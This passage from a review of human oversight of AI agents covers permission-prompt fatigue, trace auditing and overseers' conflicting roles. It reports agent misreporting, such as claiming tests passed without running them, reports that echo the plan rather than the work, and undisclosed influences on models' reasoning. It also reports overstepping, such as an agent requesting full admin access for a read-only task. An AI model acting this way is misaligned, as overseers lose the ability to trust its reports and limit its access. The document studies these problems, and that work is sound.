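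*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a simulated agent that deliberately went beyond the user's request. It compared approval of each action, automated review, and policies that users wrote in advance. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, so having users decide before the run did not solve the problem.

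### Telling danger apart, and being willing to refuse

A reviewer can approve a dangerous command because it looks the same as a harmless one, or can approve it despite suspecting a problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate these two cases. Psychologists developed the theory to study judgements based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone was played.

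Applied to permission prompts, the theory assumes that each command gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some harmless commands look worse than some dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses whenever the impression is stronger than a certain threshold. The theory describes the reviewer with two numbers, which can be worked out from the hit rate H (the share of dangerous commands refused) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless commands refused):

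d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 percent gives 0, 84 percent gives about 1, and 16 percent gives about −1.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that dangerous and harmless commands make on the reviewer. At 0, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 halfway between the two averages, positive if the reviewer is reluctant to refuse, and negative if the reviewer refuses readily.

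A reviewer who stops 84 percent of dangerous commands and 16 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2, and so does a reviewer who stops 98 percent and 50 percent. They are therefore equally good at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, but the second reviewer, with a c of about −1, is more inclined to refuse.

For the testers in the Anthropic experiment, H is 0.136 and F is unknown. Suppose that F was 3 percent. This is an assumption, borrowed from the share of requests that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work, and those were different people doing different tasks. Then:

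z(0.136) ≈ −1.10 and z(0.03) ≈ −1.88

d′ ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c ≈ (1.10 + 1.88) / 2 = 1.49

On this assumption, the testers were poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to refuse. If the true false-alarm rate was 1 percent, d′ rises to 1.23, and if it was 10 percent, d′ drops to 0.18, so their ability to recognise danger could have been anything from fair to almost nil. The criterion changes much less, from 1.71 at 1 percent to 1.19 at 10 percent. It stays well above 0, so the testers would still be reluctant to refuse across this range.

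Telling people to be more careful would not accomplish much, as the example also shows. If the testers kept a d′ of 0.78 but moved their threshold to the halfway point, they would stop about 65 percent of dangerous commands, nearly five times as many as before, but would also refuse about 35 percent of harmless ones. To match the classifier's 89 percent, they would have to refuse about two-thirds of harmless commands, and the agent could hardly get anything done. Prompts that make dangerous commands look different from safe ones would help more, because they would raise d′.

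### Why most refusals are unnecessary

In the experiment, every tester was certain to meet a dangerous command. In ordinary use such commands are rare, and this changes what a refusal is worth. If p is the share of prompts that are dangerous, the share of refusals that stop something dangerous is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

Nobody has published a reliable value for p, the share of prompts that are dangerous. If it is one in a thousand, and the hit rate is still 13.6 percent and the assumed false-alarm rate 3 percent, then 10 out of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and the user refuses one or two of them. The user also refuses about 300 of the 9,990 harmless prompts, so fewer than one refusal in 200 stops anything dangerous.

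Getting better at spotting dangerous commands would only partly help. A user who caught all ten dangerous commands but still refused 3 percent of the harmless ones would be right in about 3 percent of refusals. Even if one prompt in a hundred was dangerous, more than 95 percent of refusals by a user with the original hit rate would be unnecessary.

Each unnecessary refusal wastes the user's time, because the agent has to find another way or the user has to look into the command and then allow it after all. Approving a dangerous command, however, often has no visible consequence at the time. Users therefore learn from experience that refusing isn't worth the effort. Their reluctance to refuse may look like carelessness in an experiment but may still be a reasonable response to the prompts they normally see, unless a single mistake could do serious harm.

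### When researchers measured both rates

Hossain and colleagues recorded both hits and false alarms. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent to approve or deny, in tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Half the requests were harmless, and half violated what the user had asked for. Four groups of 20 each used a different kind of prompt. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the log but connected them, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

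The table gives the results as refusals. The values of d′ and c come from applying the formulas above to the pooled counts.

| Prompt | Refused unsafe requests | Refused harmless requests | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
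| Connected summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

With the plainest prompt, people approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. With more information, they became better at recognising unsafe requests and also more willing to refuse requests in general. Counting only the unsafe requests would have made the whole improvement look like better recognition.

The effect of moving from the log to the connected summary is the least certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

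The hit rate of 45 percent is much higher than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, but the settings were very different. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. They made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, too few to cause much fatigue. Reviewing requests was also their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to code. Fresh, alert reviewers probably can't do much better than 45 percent with a plain prompt.

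More informative prompts also took longer to answer. Compared with the short description, the log added about 22 seconds to the median decision. For someone who answers a hundred prompts a day, that would be about 37 minutes of extra reading. The improvement in the table might not last at that volume, and the experiment was too short to test this.

### What doctors do with repeated alerts

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. When a doctor opens a patient's file or prescribes a drug, the software may show a reminder or a warning. Clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts, according to a review cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The paper distinguishes two possible explanations that the phrase "alert fatigue" tends to blur. One is cognitive overload, in which people get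 too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert as they get used to it.

One study examined the records of 112 clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

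The results favoured the overload explanation. For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, their likelihood of accepting any one of them was 30 percent lower in relative terms, so an acceptance rate of 20 percent would become 14 percent. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

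Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. Of the six newly introduced reminders they could follow over time, only one, for flu vaccines, showed an early peak and then a decline, and many patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six is a small number, and they cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. Their own study was also observational. They could not tell which alerts the clinicians were right to override, so a lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean worse care.

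If overload also explains approval fatigue, changing the prompts' colour or wording will not help much, and designers should concentrate on removing uninformative prompts. Anthropic's figures cannot show whether overload is the cause, because testers who had answered 50 prompts had seen many uninformative requests and had also grown used to the prompt's appearance.

Clinical reminders and permission prompts also fail differently when users are tired. A tired doctor dismisses the reminder, which usually takes less work than accepting it, and decides without advice that may have been poor anyway. For a tired programmer, approving a command is easier than refusing it, so inattention lets the agent proceed with the user's apparent consent.

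### Checking that the user has understood

Fewer prompts would reduce overload, but someone still has to understand the ones that remain. A comprehension gate requires users to show that they know what an action will do before they can approve it. It is similar to the forcing functions that Ghosh and colleagues tried on plans, but it applies to a single action.

Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes a pilot study of such gates in high-school computer science classes. The study compares ordinary confirmation, a gate at which the student independently predicts what the agent's action will do, and verification questions that the agent generates. The prompts include planted misbehaviour, such as a hidden change to a setting, an action that differs from the one described, an omitted side effect, a misleading summary or a substituted software component.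 The study tracks how often students catch the misbehaviour and how often they flag harmless requests, so it would supply both rates needed for signal detection.

The published abstract gives no results, and no other evidence yet shows whether comprehension gates work for permission prompts. Students in a classroom exercise also differ from developers with a day's work to finish. A gate on every prompt would multiply the effort that already drives people to choose "always allow", so a workable version would probably have to be limited to actions that are hard or impossible to undo. If the agent writes the verification questions, an attacker who has taken control of the agent may also control the questions, and could use them to steer the user away from the harmful part of the action. Sabri includes this problem in the test.

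## Auditing a long and scattered record after the run

Someone who checks a finished run is better placed than someone who answers a permission prompt, because the agent is not waiting for a reply and the whole run is available to read. Passi and Singh call this work post-hoc auditing and find that researchers, policymakers and companies discuss it more than any other form of oversight. Auditing works only if the person can find the error in the trace.

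### What a trace contains

The table lists the usual parts of a trace. Products arrange them differently, and an agent working alone produces no messages between agents.

| Part | What it holds | Where the user finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model's stated grounds for its next step | Between the actions, often shortened or hidden |
| Tool arguments | The details passed to a tool, such as a web address or a command | Inside each action, often after a click to expand it |
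| Results | What the tool returned, such as page text or an error message | Below the action or in a raw log |
| Screenshots | Pictures of the browser at certain moments | In a separate panel |
| Changed files | Documents or code that the agent created or edited | In the user's folders, or in a comparison of old and new versions |
| Messages between agents | Instructions and replies, when several agents share a task | In a communication log |
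| Final summary | The answer and a short account of the work | At the end of the conversation |

Parts of the record may be missing or incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Only 670 contained separate reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters, or about seven words. The software had probably stored summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text.

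Screenshots have gaps too. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared materials for a later study, they had to retake some of Magentic-UI's screenshots by hand. The software had captured some pages before they finished loading, and sometimes the agent had used text from further down the page than the screenshot showed.

### One question, several places to look

A parent who receives an answer to the aquarium question might reasonably ask why the agent used a particular source for the youth price. To find out from the trace, they would have to do roughly the following:

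1. Read the final summary, which gives the saving but may not mention the youth price at all.
2. Find the calculation, either in the reasoning text or in a tool call that ran some code, to see which price went into it.
3. Go back to the page the agent opened before that, and read the web address in the tool arguments to see whose page it was.
4. Read the result of that tool call to check whether the page contained the price. If it didn't, the figure is an estimate or comes from somewhere else.
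5. Open the screenshot to see which date and which kind of visitor the price was for.
6. Return to the search results to see which other sources the agent could have used, and to the reasoning text for any stated reason for the choice.

None of these places has the whole answer, and the parent has to match them up by their order in the run. The last step may also fail, because the reasoning text may not include a reason.

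Steps the agent failed to take are even harder to find. If it never opened the aquarium's membership terms, nothing in the trace will show that the cheaper Dual Plus pass might have covered the family. The parent would have to think of the missing step unprompted.

### Half an hour to read one run

Passi and Singh illustrate how long a trace can be with an example from a 2025 study by Epperson and colleagues. Epperson's team asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. One agent plans and coordinates, and the others write code, run code, handle files and browse the web. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words.

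The messages would take about 30 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an assumed speed for an adult reading ordinary prose. They would take 40 minutes at 180 words a minute and 24 at 300. A careful check would probably take longer, since a log like this mixes prose with code and web text, and the reader has to keep going back to earlier messages. Someone checking only one city could search for its name and finish much sooner, but only if they already knew which city was likely to be wrong.

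Half an hour of checking may be more than the task is worth. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that when communication with an agent is cumbersome, people either put less effort into checking or spend longer checking than they would have spent doing the task themselves.

Experience with agents doesn't seem to make traces much easier to read. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed twelve people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched an agent work to catch its mistakes, and some occasionally caught one, such as looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly described the traces as illegible. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it."

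### What Magentic-UI's users missed

Magentic-UI is designed to make the trace more manageable by linking its text to screenshots. The software takes screenshots at regular intervals and shows them beside the text, and an icon next to an action opens the matching one. When the user collapses a group of actions, a summary replaces it. The trace ends with a "Final Answer" and a summary of the process.

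In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched how people checked an agent's work with this display. The twelve participants were familiar with agents but had never used Magentic-UI. After a demonstration and a practice task, each ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check work while multitasking. The tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to an online cart, to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website and save them in an alphabetised file, and to answer the aquarium question. Participants could edit the plans and try again.

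Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium question in ten of twelve.

The pizza error came from a false entry in the trace. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant had checked the text but should have looked at the screenshot side of the display.

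In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. Only one of the ten attempts produced the full correct list. The researchers also accepted three incomplete but reasonable lists, so stricter marking would have counted more failures.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and even they did not arrive at the correct answer. Correcting the estimate meant finding the real price on a website where prices vary by date, and deciding which date to use. Of three participants who noticed the varying prices, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

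How people decided when to look at the trace helps explain the errors. Nine of the twelve complained that the text, screenshots or plans were verbose, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Four concentrated on the final result, and four checked further only if something in it looked wrong. Judging by the result is a sensible way to catch an absurd answer, but an estimated youth price doesn't look odd, so nothing in the result prompts the user to open the trace.

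The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many errors people would have caught with a different display or with no trace at all. The participants were new to the system and had an hour for three tasks and an interview. A careful user with one task and more time would probably do better. But the conditions were close to how people said they wanted to use agents, since most hoped to do something else while the agent worked.

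### Whether more reasoning text helps

Showing people more of an agent's reasoning may not help them catch its errors. Pu and colleagues cite *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that verbose reasoning traces can impair people's performance and leave their self-assessment uncalibrated. The experiment's result is less clear-cut than this citation suggests.

Fernandes and colleagues analysed the work of 559 people who each used an AI chatbot to help solve ten logic problems like those on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems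 they had solved correctly.

| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw the full reasoning solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, but they did not notice that they had done worse. All three groups guessed that they had solved about eight. The full-reasoning group overestimated its score by more than the answer-only group only because it had solved fewer.

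The length of the text may not be the reason the third group did worse. The first two groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers gave the third group gpt-oss-20b, whose full reasoning is visible. They also hid the answer behind a button for that group alone. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, so a difference in their accuracy doesn't explain the result, but the quality of the reasoning text and the extra button could each have made a difference. Only the comparison between the first two groups keeps the model the same, and it found that adding a summary raised trust without changing performance. This discouraging result is the more useful one for anyone designing an agent's final report.

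Another experiment with LSAT problems, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), had a better outcome. People who saw explanations written by a language model were more accurate than people with other kinds of support. They accepted the AI's correct answers 89.2 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, the highest rate of any group. Explanations can therefore help people catch mistakes, though these readers still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

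People do much better when the reasoning is short and the error is easy to see. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 participants pieces of reasoning averaging about four steps, some with a planted error, and compared six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7 percent of the correct pieces. With a format that puts a plan before the steps that carry it out, they located only 57.1 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent of the correct pieces. Yet more participants chose this format as their overall favourite than any other.

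The false-alarm percentages appear to come from about 25 judgements per format, so 7.7 and 19.2 percent correspond to two and five mistaken judgements. The gap in finding errors is larger and harder to explain by chance. It suggests that readers can like tidy headings and sub-steps that don't help them check the content.

The text that a model produces while solving a problem was not designed for a reader. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) used traces from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The long R1 traces were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding, and found summaries easier to follow.

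None of these experiments used an agent's trace. Everything needed to check the reasoning in a logic problem is on one page, whereas checking an agent's trace may require opening a website or a changed file. Still, their results suggest that simply displaying more reasoning text is unlikely to solve the problem.

### What the agent's final report leaves out

A summary can spare users from reading a trace that takes half an hour, and many developers already rely on summaries and spot checks. However, the agent's language model usually writes the summary. If the model treated an estimated price as a fact during the run, the summary is likely to do the same. A user who wants to check the summary has to go back to the full trace.

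Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work reaches its final report. Their 5,851 sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, which the harness logged as they happened. The researchers used a language model to split each final report into separate claims, such as "fixed the login bug" or "all tests pass". They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, by file name or command where possible and with the help of a language model otherwise. The share of the work that a report leaves out is

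omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log).

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6 percent of actions.

This figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, such a report could cover at most 4 of the 59, or 7 percent, however good it was. "Updated all the import statements" might accurately describe twenty edits, but it would count as one. The study shows that a reader learns about very few individual actions from the report, but not whether the missing ones mattered. It counted 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and its contents, but did not report how many of these the final reports mentioned, which is the number an overseer would want most.

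In a second test, a language model read only the report and tried to list the kinds of action in the log. It scored 0.202 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its guesses that were right with how much of the log it recovered. Report length limits this score in the same way.

The reports left out about as much whether or not the work was good. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A user therefore can't judge the quality of the work by how complete the report seems.

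### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

The same study tested whether final reports drift towards the plan when the agent has departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then compared the sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If P is the plan, L the log and R the report, and |P| and |R| are the lengths of the plan and the report, then

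divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|.

Divergence is 0 when the agent did everything in the plan, in order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. If the report claims that the agent edited the file and ran the tests, both claims fit the plan but only one fits the log, so repair is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. If the report mentions only the edit, repair is 0.

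In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair scores rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log when agents kept to their plans, and resembled the plan more when agents departed furthest from it. Users have the least reason to look further when a report matches the plan they approved, but some of those reports describe steps that never happened.

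Part of the correlation may come from the method. Both scores compare something with the log, so if the software misclassified a test run in the log, divergence and repair would both rise even if the report was accurate. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the result changed little, but that control would not remove such errors.

They also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were false, but reported that the attempt failed. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and a person who checked 99 of its judgements agreed with only 56 percent of them. The model judged far more claims to be supported than the person did. The person found no supporting action for 63 of the 99 claims, but this isn't an error rate, because the researchers had not chosen the sample to represent reports in general.

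In one case, an agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed changes to a shared repository, but the last command in the log only displays the state of the files. Users most want to know about outcomes, and they are least likely to question claims like these because a developer who reads that the tests passed has no obvious reason to run them again. *CURA* also reports false claims of success by agents that operate a computer.

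### Whether the stated reasoning drove the agent

A user who distrusts the report can read the agent's reasoning text or ask the agent why it did something. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested how far users can rely on either. The researchers inserted short pieces of made-up reasoning containing hints into the section where a model works through a problem before answering. The model continued as if it had generated the text itself. Across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models, the hints reliably changed the answers. But when the researchers asked the models directly about the influence, their replies systematically left it out.

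Changing the reasoning text changes the answer, so the text can be worth reading. A reply to a question asked after the run is weaker evidence, because the model generates it as new text and may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. If the parent asks why the agent used a travel blog, an answer such as "because it had the most recent prices" could be true, but it could just as well be made up.

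The reasoning text can also leave out things that mattered. The same paper cites two studies from 2025. In one, by Arcuschin and colleagues, models corrected their own reasoning errors without mentioning the correction. In the other, by Baker and colleagues, models produced harmless-looking reasoning while behaving harmfully. Inserting hints is an artificial test, and it does not show how often stated reasons mislead in everyday use. But it gives users a good reason to prefer the tool calls and their results when the reasoning text differs from them, because the harness records the calls and results independently of what the model writes about them.

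### Right-looking results from the wrong method

The log is more reliable than the agent's account, but someone has to decide to read it. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists gave agents ordinary research tasks and judged whether the work was acceptable. In one task, the agent had to use video data to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The proper method was to average the speed of each fly and then average those results across the group.

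The agent produced a neat file with values inside the range the scientists had set as correct, and they initially believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed how it had reached the values, they found that it had in effect duplicated one fly's data to stand in for all of them. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

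An agent's method matters even when its answer is right. Suppose an agent is asked for the average speed of three flies but reports the middle speed instead. If the flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second, its answer of 10 is correct. If the third fly moves at 18, the average is 12, but the agent still reports 10. Someone who checked only the first result would conclude that the agent could do the task and might trust it with the next set of data.

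Ryo also described how labels can become misaligned with video frames. Another task was to label each frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The work may pass between Python, which numbers list items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent doesn't account for this difference, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

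Ryo's quick check for this kind of analysis was to plot the movements of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, an earlier step has gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds and catches gross errors without anyone reading the trace. But the lines can still alternate when the labels are off by one frame. To find that error, a reviewer would have to know that the two languages count differently and look for the missing correction in the code, or compare some of the labels with the video frame by frame.

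## One person as authoriser, accuracy checker and safety evaluator

The scientists in Ryo's laboratory asked only whether other scientists would accept an agent's method, and they knew enough biology and programming to find out. An ordinary user has to check the agent's work too, but also has to decide beforehand what the agent may do and watch for harm while it works.

Mitchell and colleagues trace this combination of duties to three fields in which "human in the loop" meant different things. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the person authorised consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's feedback helped train the system. Someone who uses an agent has all of these duties and is also the customer who wants the job done.

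### Three checks and a task to finish

The table lists what each role demands. Mitchell and colleagues also mention foreseeing an action's consequences, which the table includes under judging safety because both require the same knowledge.

| Role | Question | What the person needs to know | When they must answer | Cost of a wrong yes | Cost of a wrong no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | May the agent do this? | What they asked for, and what they have the right to permit | Before the action | The agent uses power nobody meant to give it | Legitimate work stops |
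| Accuracy checker | Is this correct, and does it do the job? | The subject, the sources and the method | Before anyone relies on the result, including the agent in its next step | An error spreads to later steps or the final answer | Someone redoes good work |
| Safety evaluator | Whom or what could this harm? | Side effects, who else they affect, and whether anyone can undo them | Before any step that is hard to undo | Damage, perhaps permanent and perhaps to strangers | A harmless task takes longer or fails |
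| User | Is it done yet? | What they wanted and why | As soon as possible | They stop with the task unfinished or wrong | They spend more time than the task was worth |

The consequences in the last two columns often fall on different people. A wrong no wastes the user's time, which the user notices at once. A wrong yes may harm a customer or a colleague weeks later, and the user may never hear of it.

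A permission prompt also uses a single button for authorising an action, confirming its accuracy and judging its safety. A user who clicks "Allow" may have considered only whether the command looks like a sensible next step. The software still treats the click as permission, and an employer who later reads the log may take the click as proof that someone judged the action safe.

### An agent that reached for too much access

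Anthropic reported a case from its own offices in August 2026 in which these questions have different answers. Someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only billing access, which lets a person see a company's cloud spending without changing anything. The agent tried to use a role (a bundle of permissions) that grants full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier that checks Claude Code's actions blocked the attempt. Anthropic does not say whether the agent then found a safer way on its own or checked with the user first.

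Suppose there had been no classifier, the access had been for a colleague in the accounts department, and the engineer who made the request had seen a permission prompt.

As authoriser, the engineer compares the access role with the request. The request was for reading bills and the role permits everything, so the engineer should not approve it. The engineer would also have to know whether they were entitled to give anyone full control of the account, since an employee can want a task done without having that authority.

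As accuracy checker, the engineer asks whether the access role works, and it probably does, because the colleague can log in and open the invoices. A strict checker would count "read-only" as part of the requirement and reject the role, but the obvious test is to open an invoice, which the role passes.

The safety evaluator has to consider what else the role allows, such as deleting servers, reading customers' data or creating more administrators. The colleague in accounts has no reason to do any of this, but anyone who stole their password could. The engineer may be able to check an invoice but not know enough about security to see this danger.

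Some variations on the case show that none of the three answers can stand in for the others.

| What the agent proposes | Within the request? | Does the job? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only billing access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full administrative control | No | Yes | No |
| Full administrative control, after the engineer asked for exactly that | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read-only billing access that lacks the permission to open invoices | Yes | No | Yes |
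| Read-only access to billing and also to the list of servers | No | Yes | Probably |

If the engineer had asked for full control, a check on authority would have found no problem, and only a check on safety would have. If the role had lacked one permission, the colleague would have been the first to notice.

Anthropic chose this incident as one of three to show the value of its classifier, and it did not publish the command or the role's name. An engineer might have immediately refused a role called "administrator", or might have approved a less obvious name without thinking. According to Anthropic, the classifier detected a mismatch between what the user requested and what the roles would have granted. Comparing the two is the authoriser's job, and software is suited to it because both the request and the permissions exist as text. Judging whether it is dangerous to give a particular colleague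 full control takes more context.

### Conflict or only too much work

Organisational psychologists use the terms role conflict and role overload for problems faced by people with several duties. In their 1964 book *Organizational Stress*, Robert Kahn and colleagues described role conflict as facing several pressures at once, where complying with one makes it harder to comply with another. They described role overload as facing demands that are compatible in principle but that nobody could meet in full in the time available. John Rizzo, Robert House and Sidney Lirtzman, who published a widely used questionnaire on role conflict in 1970, instead counted a shortage of time or resources as a form of role conflict.

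For people who oversee agents, the narrower definition of conflict is more useful because it separates conflict from overload, which has different remedies. A designer can fix overload by removing work or allowing more time for it, but neither helps much when a person's duties require incompatible things. If the difficulty would disappear with unlimited time for each check, it is probably overload rather than conflict.

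A parent who buys an aquarium pass has to confirm that the youth price is real and that the payment goes to the aquarium. These checks don't interfere with each other, and a patient person could do both. The same is true of reading a command once for mistakes and again for side effects. Considerations of authority and safety also often lead to the same decision, as they did with the administrator role. When a user skips one of these checks, it is probably because there were too many.

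The true conflicts between these roles mostly involve the user's wish to finish the task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hiring. A personnel manager uses an AI system to choose candidates for interview and is also responsible for stopping the system from being unfair. If the only way to correct an unfair list is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager has to do one job worse to do the other properly, even with more time to study the list.

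An engineer with a colleague waiting for invoices is in a similar position. Refusing the administrator role is right, but it leaves the colleague waiting and the engineer with more work. Extra time for checking doesn't help an engineer who wants to finish. Wanting to finish can also affect how the engineer interprets their own authority, since a broad interpretation ends the task sooner.

Accuracy and safety can conflict even when the user is patient. The surest way to find out whether a role lets the colleague open the invoices is to grant it and see, which a safety evaluator should prevent. A test account would remove the conflict, but many people who use agents at home or in a small office don't have one.

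Rizzo, House and Lirtzman also measured role ambiguity, in which people are unsure what others expect of them. A prompt that reads only "Allow this command?" creates ambiguity because users can't tell whether they are expected to vouch for the command's purpose, correctness or consequences. This ambiguity, unlike the role conflicts, comes partly from the prompt's wording.

Some conflicts between a person's responsibilities exist before she starts using an agent. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent answers her messages and arranges her meetings. She supervises students, works with other researchers, talks to journalists, must follow her institution's confidentiality rules and owes results to a funder. On a day when the funder expects a report and a student urgently needs to talk, she can't satisfy both. She would notice the clash and choose if she were doing this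 work herself, but when the agent does it, the agent makes the choice and she may not know there was one.

In their example, the agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a slot that is already full. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. A person who approved each refusal separately would have been right each time that she had allowed the agent to decline meetings, that the slot was full, and that postponing one meeting hurts nobody. The case is invented, but it shows that checking actions one at a time, however carefully, can miss harm that appears only when the actions are viewed together.

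### Testing an ordinary user against four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They propose four conditions and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met to a degree that suits the situation.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone using an agent usually has this power, because they can refuse a call, pause the run or close the program. They don't have it over actions that an old allow-rule lets through or that have already happened. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to have an effect, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Refusing one command comes close to a pseudo-option if the agent then reaches the same result by another route. Stopping an agent an hour before a deadline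 is a real option because it works, even though the user won't like it. Zhu and Cai likewise require that overseers have meaningful alternatives. For the engineer, that might mean a way to ask for a narrower role instead of a choice between full control and no access.

Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know what the system is doing, what the risks are, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did. They may be unsure about some of this, provided they know enough to act. Ordinary users often lack this knowledge, for the reasons found in the studies of plans, prompts and traces. Having several roles makes the problem worse, because each requires different knowledge. The engineer may fully understand the request and know a fair amount about cloud roles, but have no idea what a thief could do with one.

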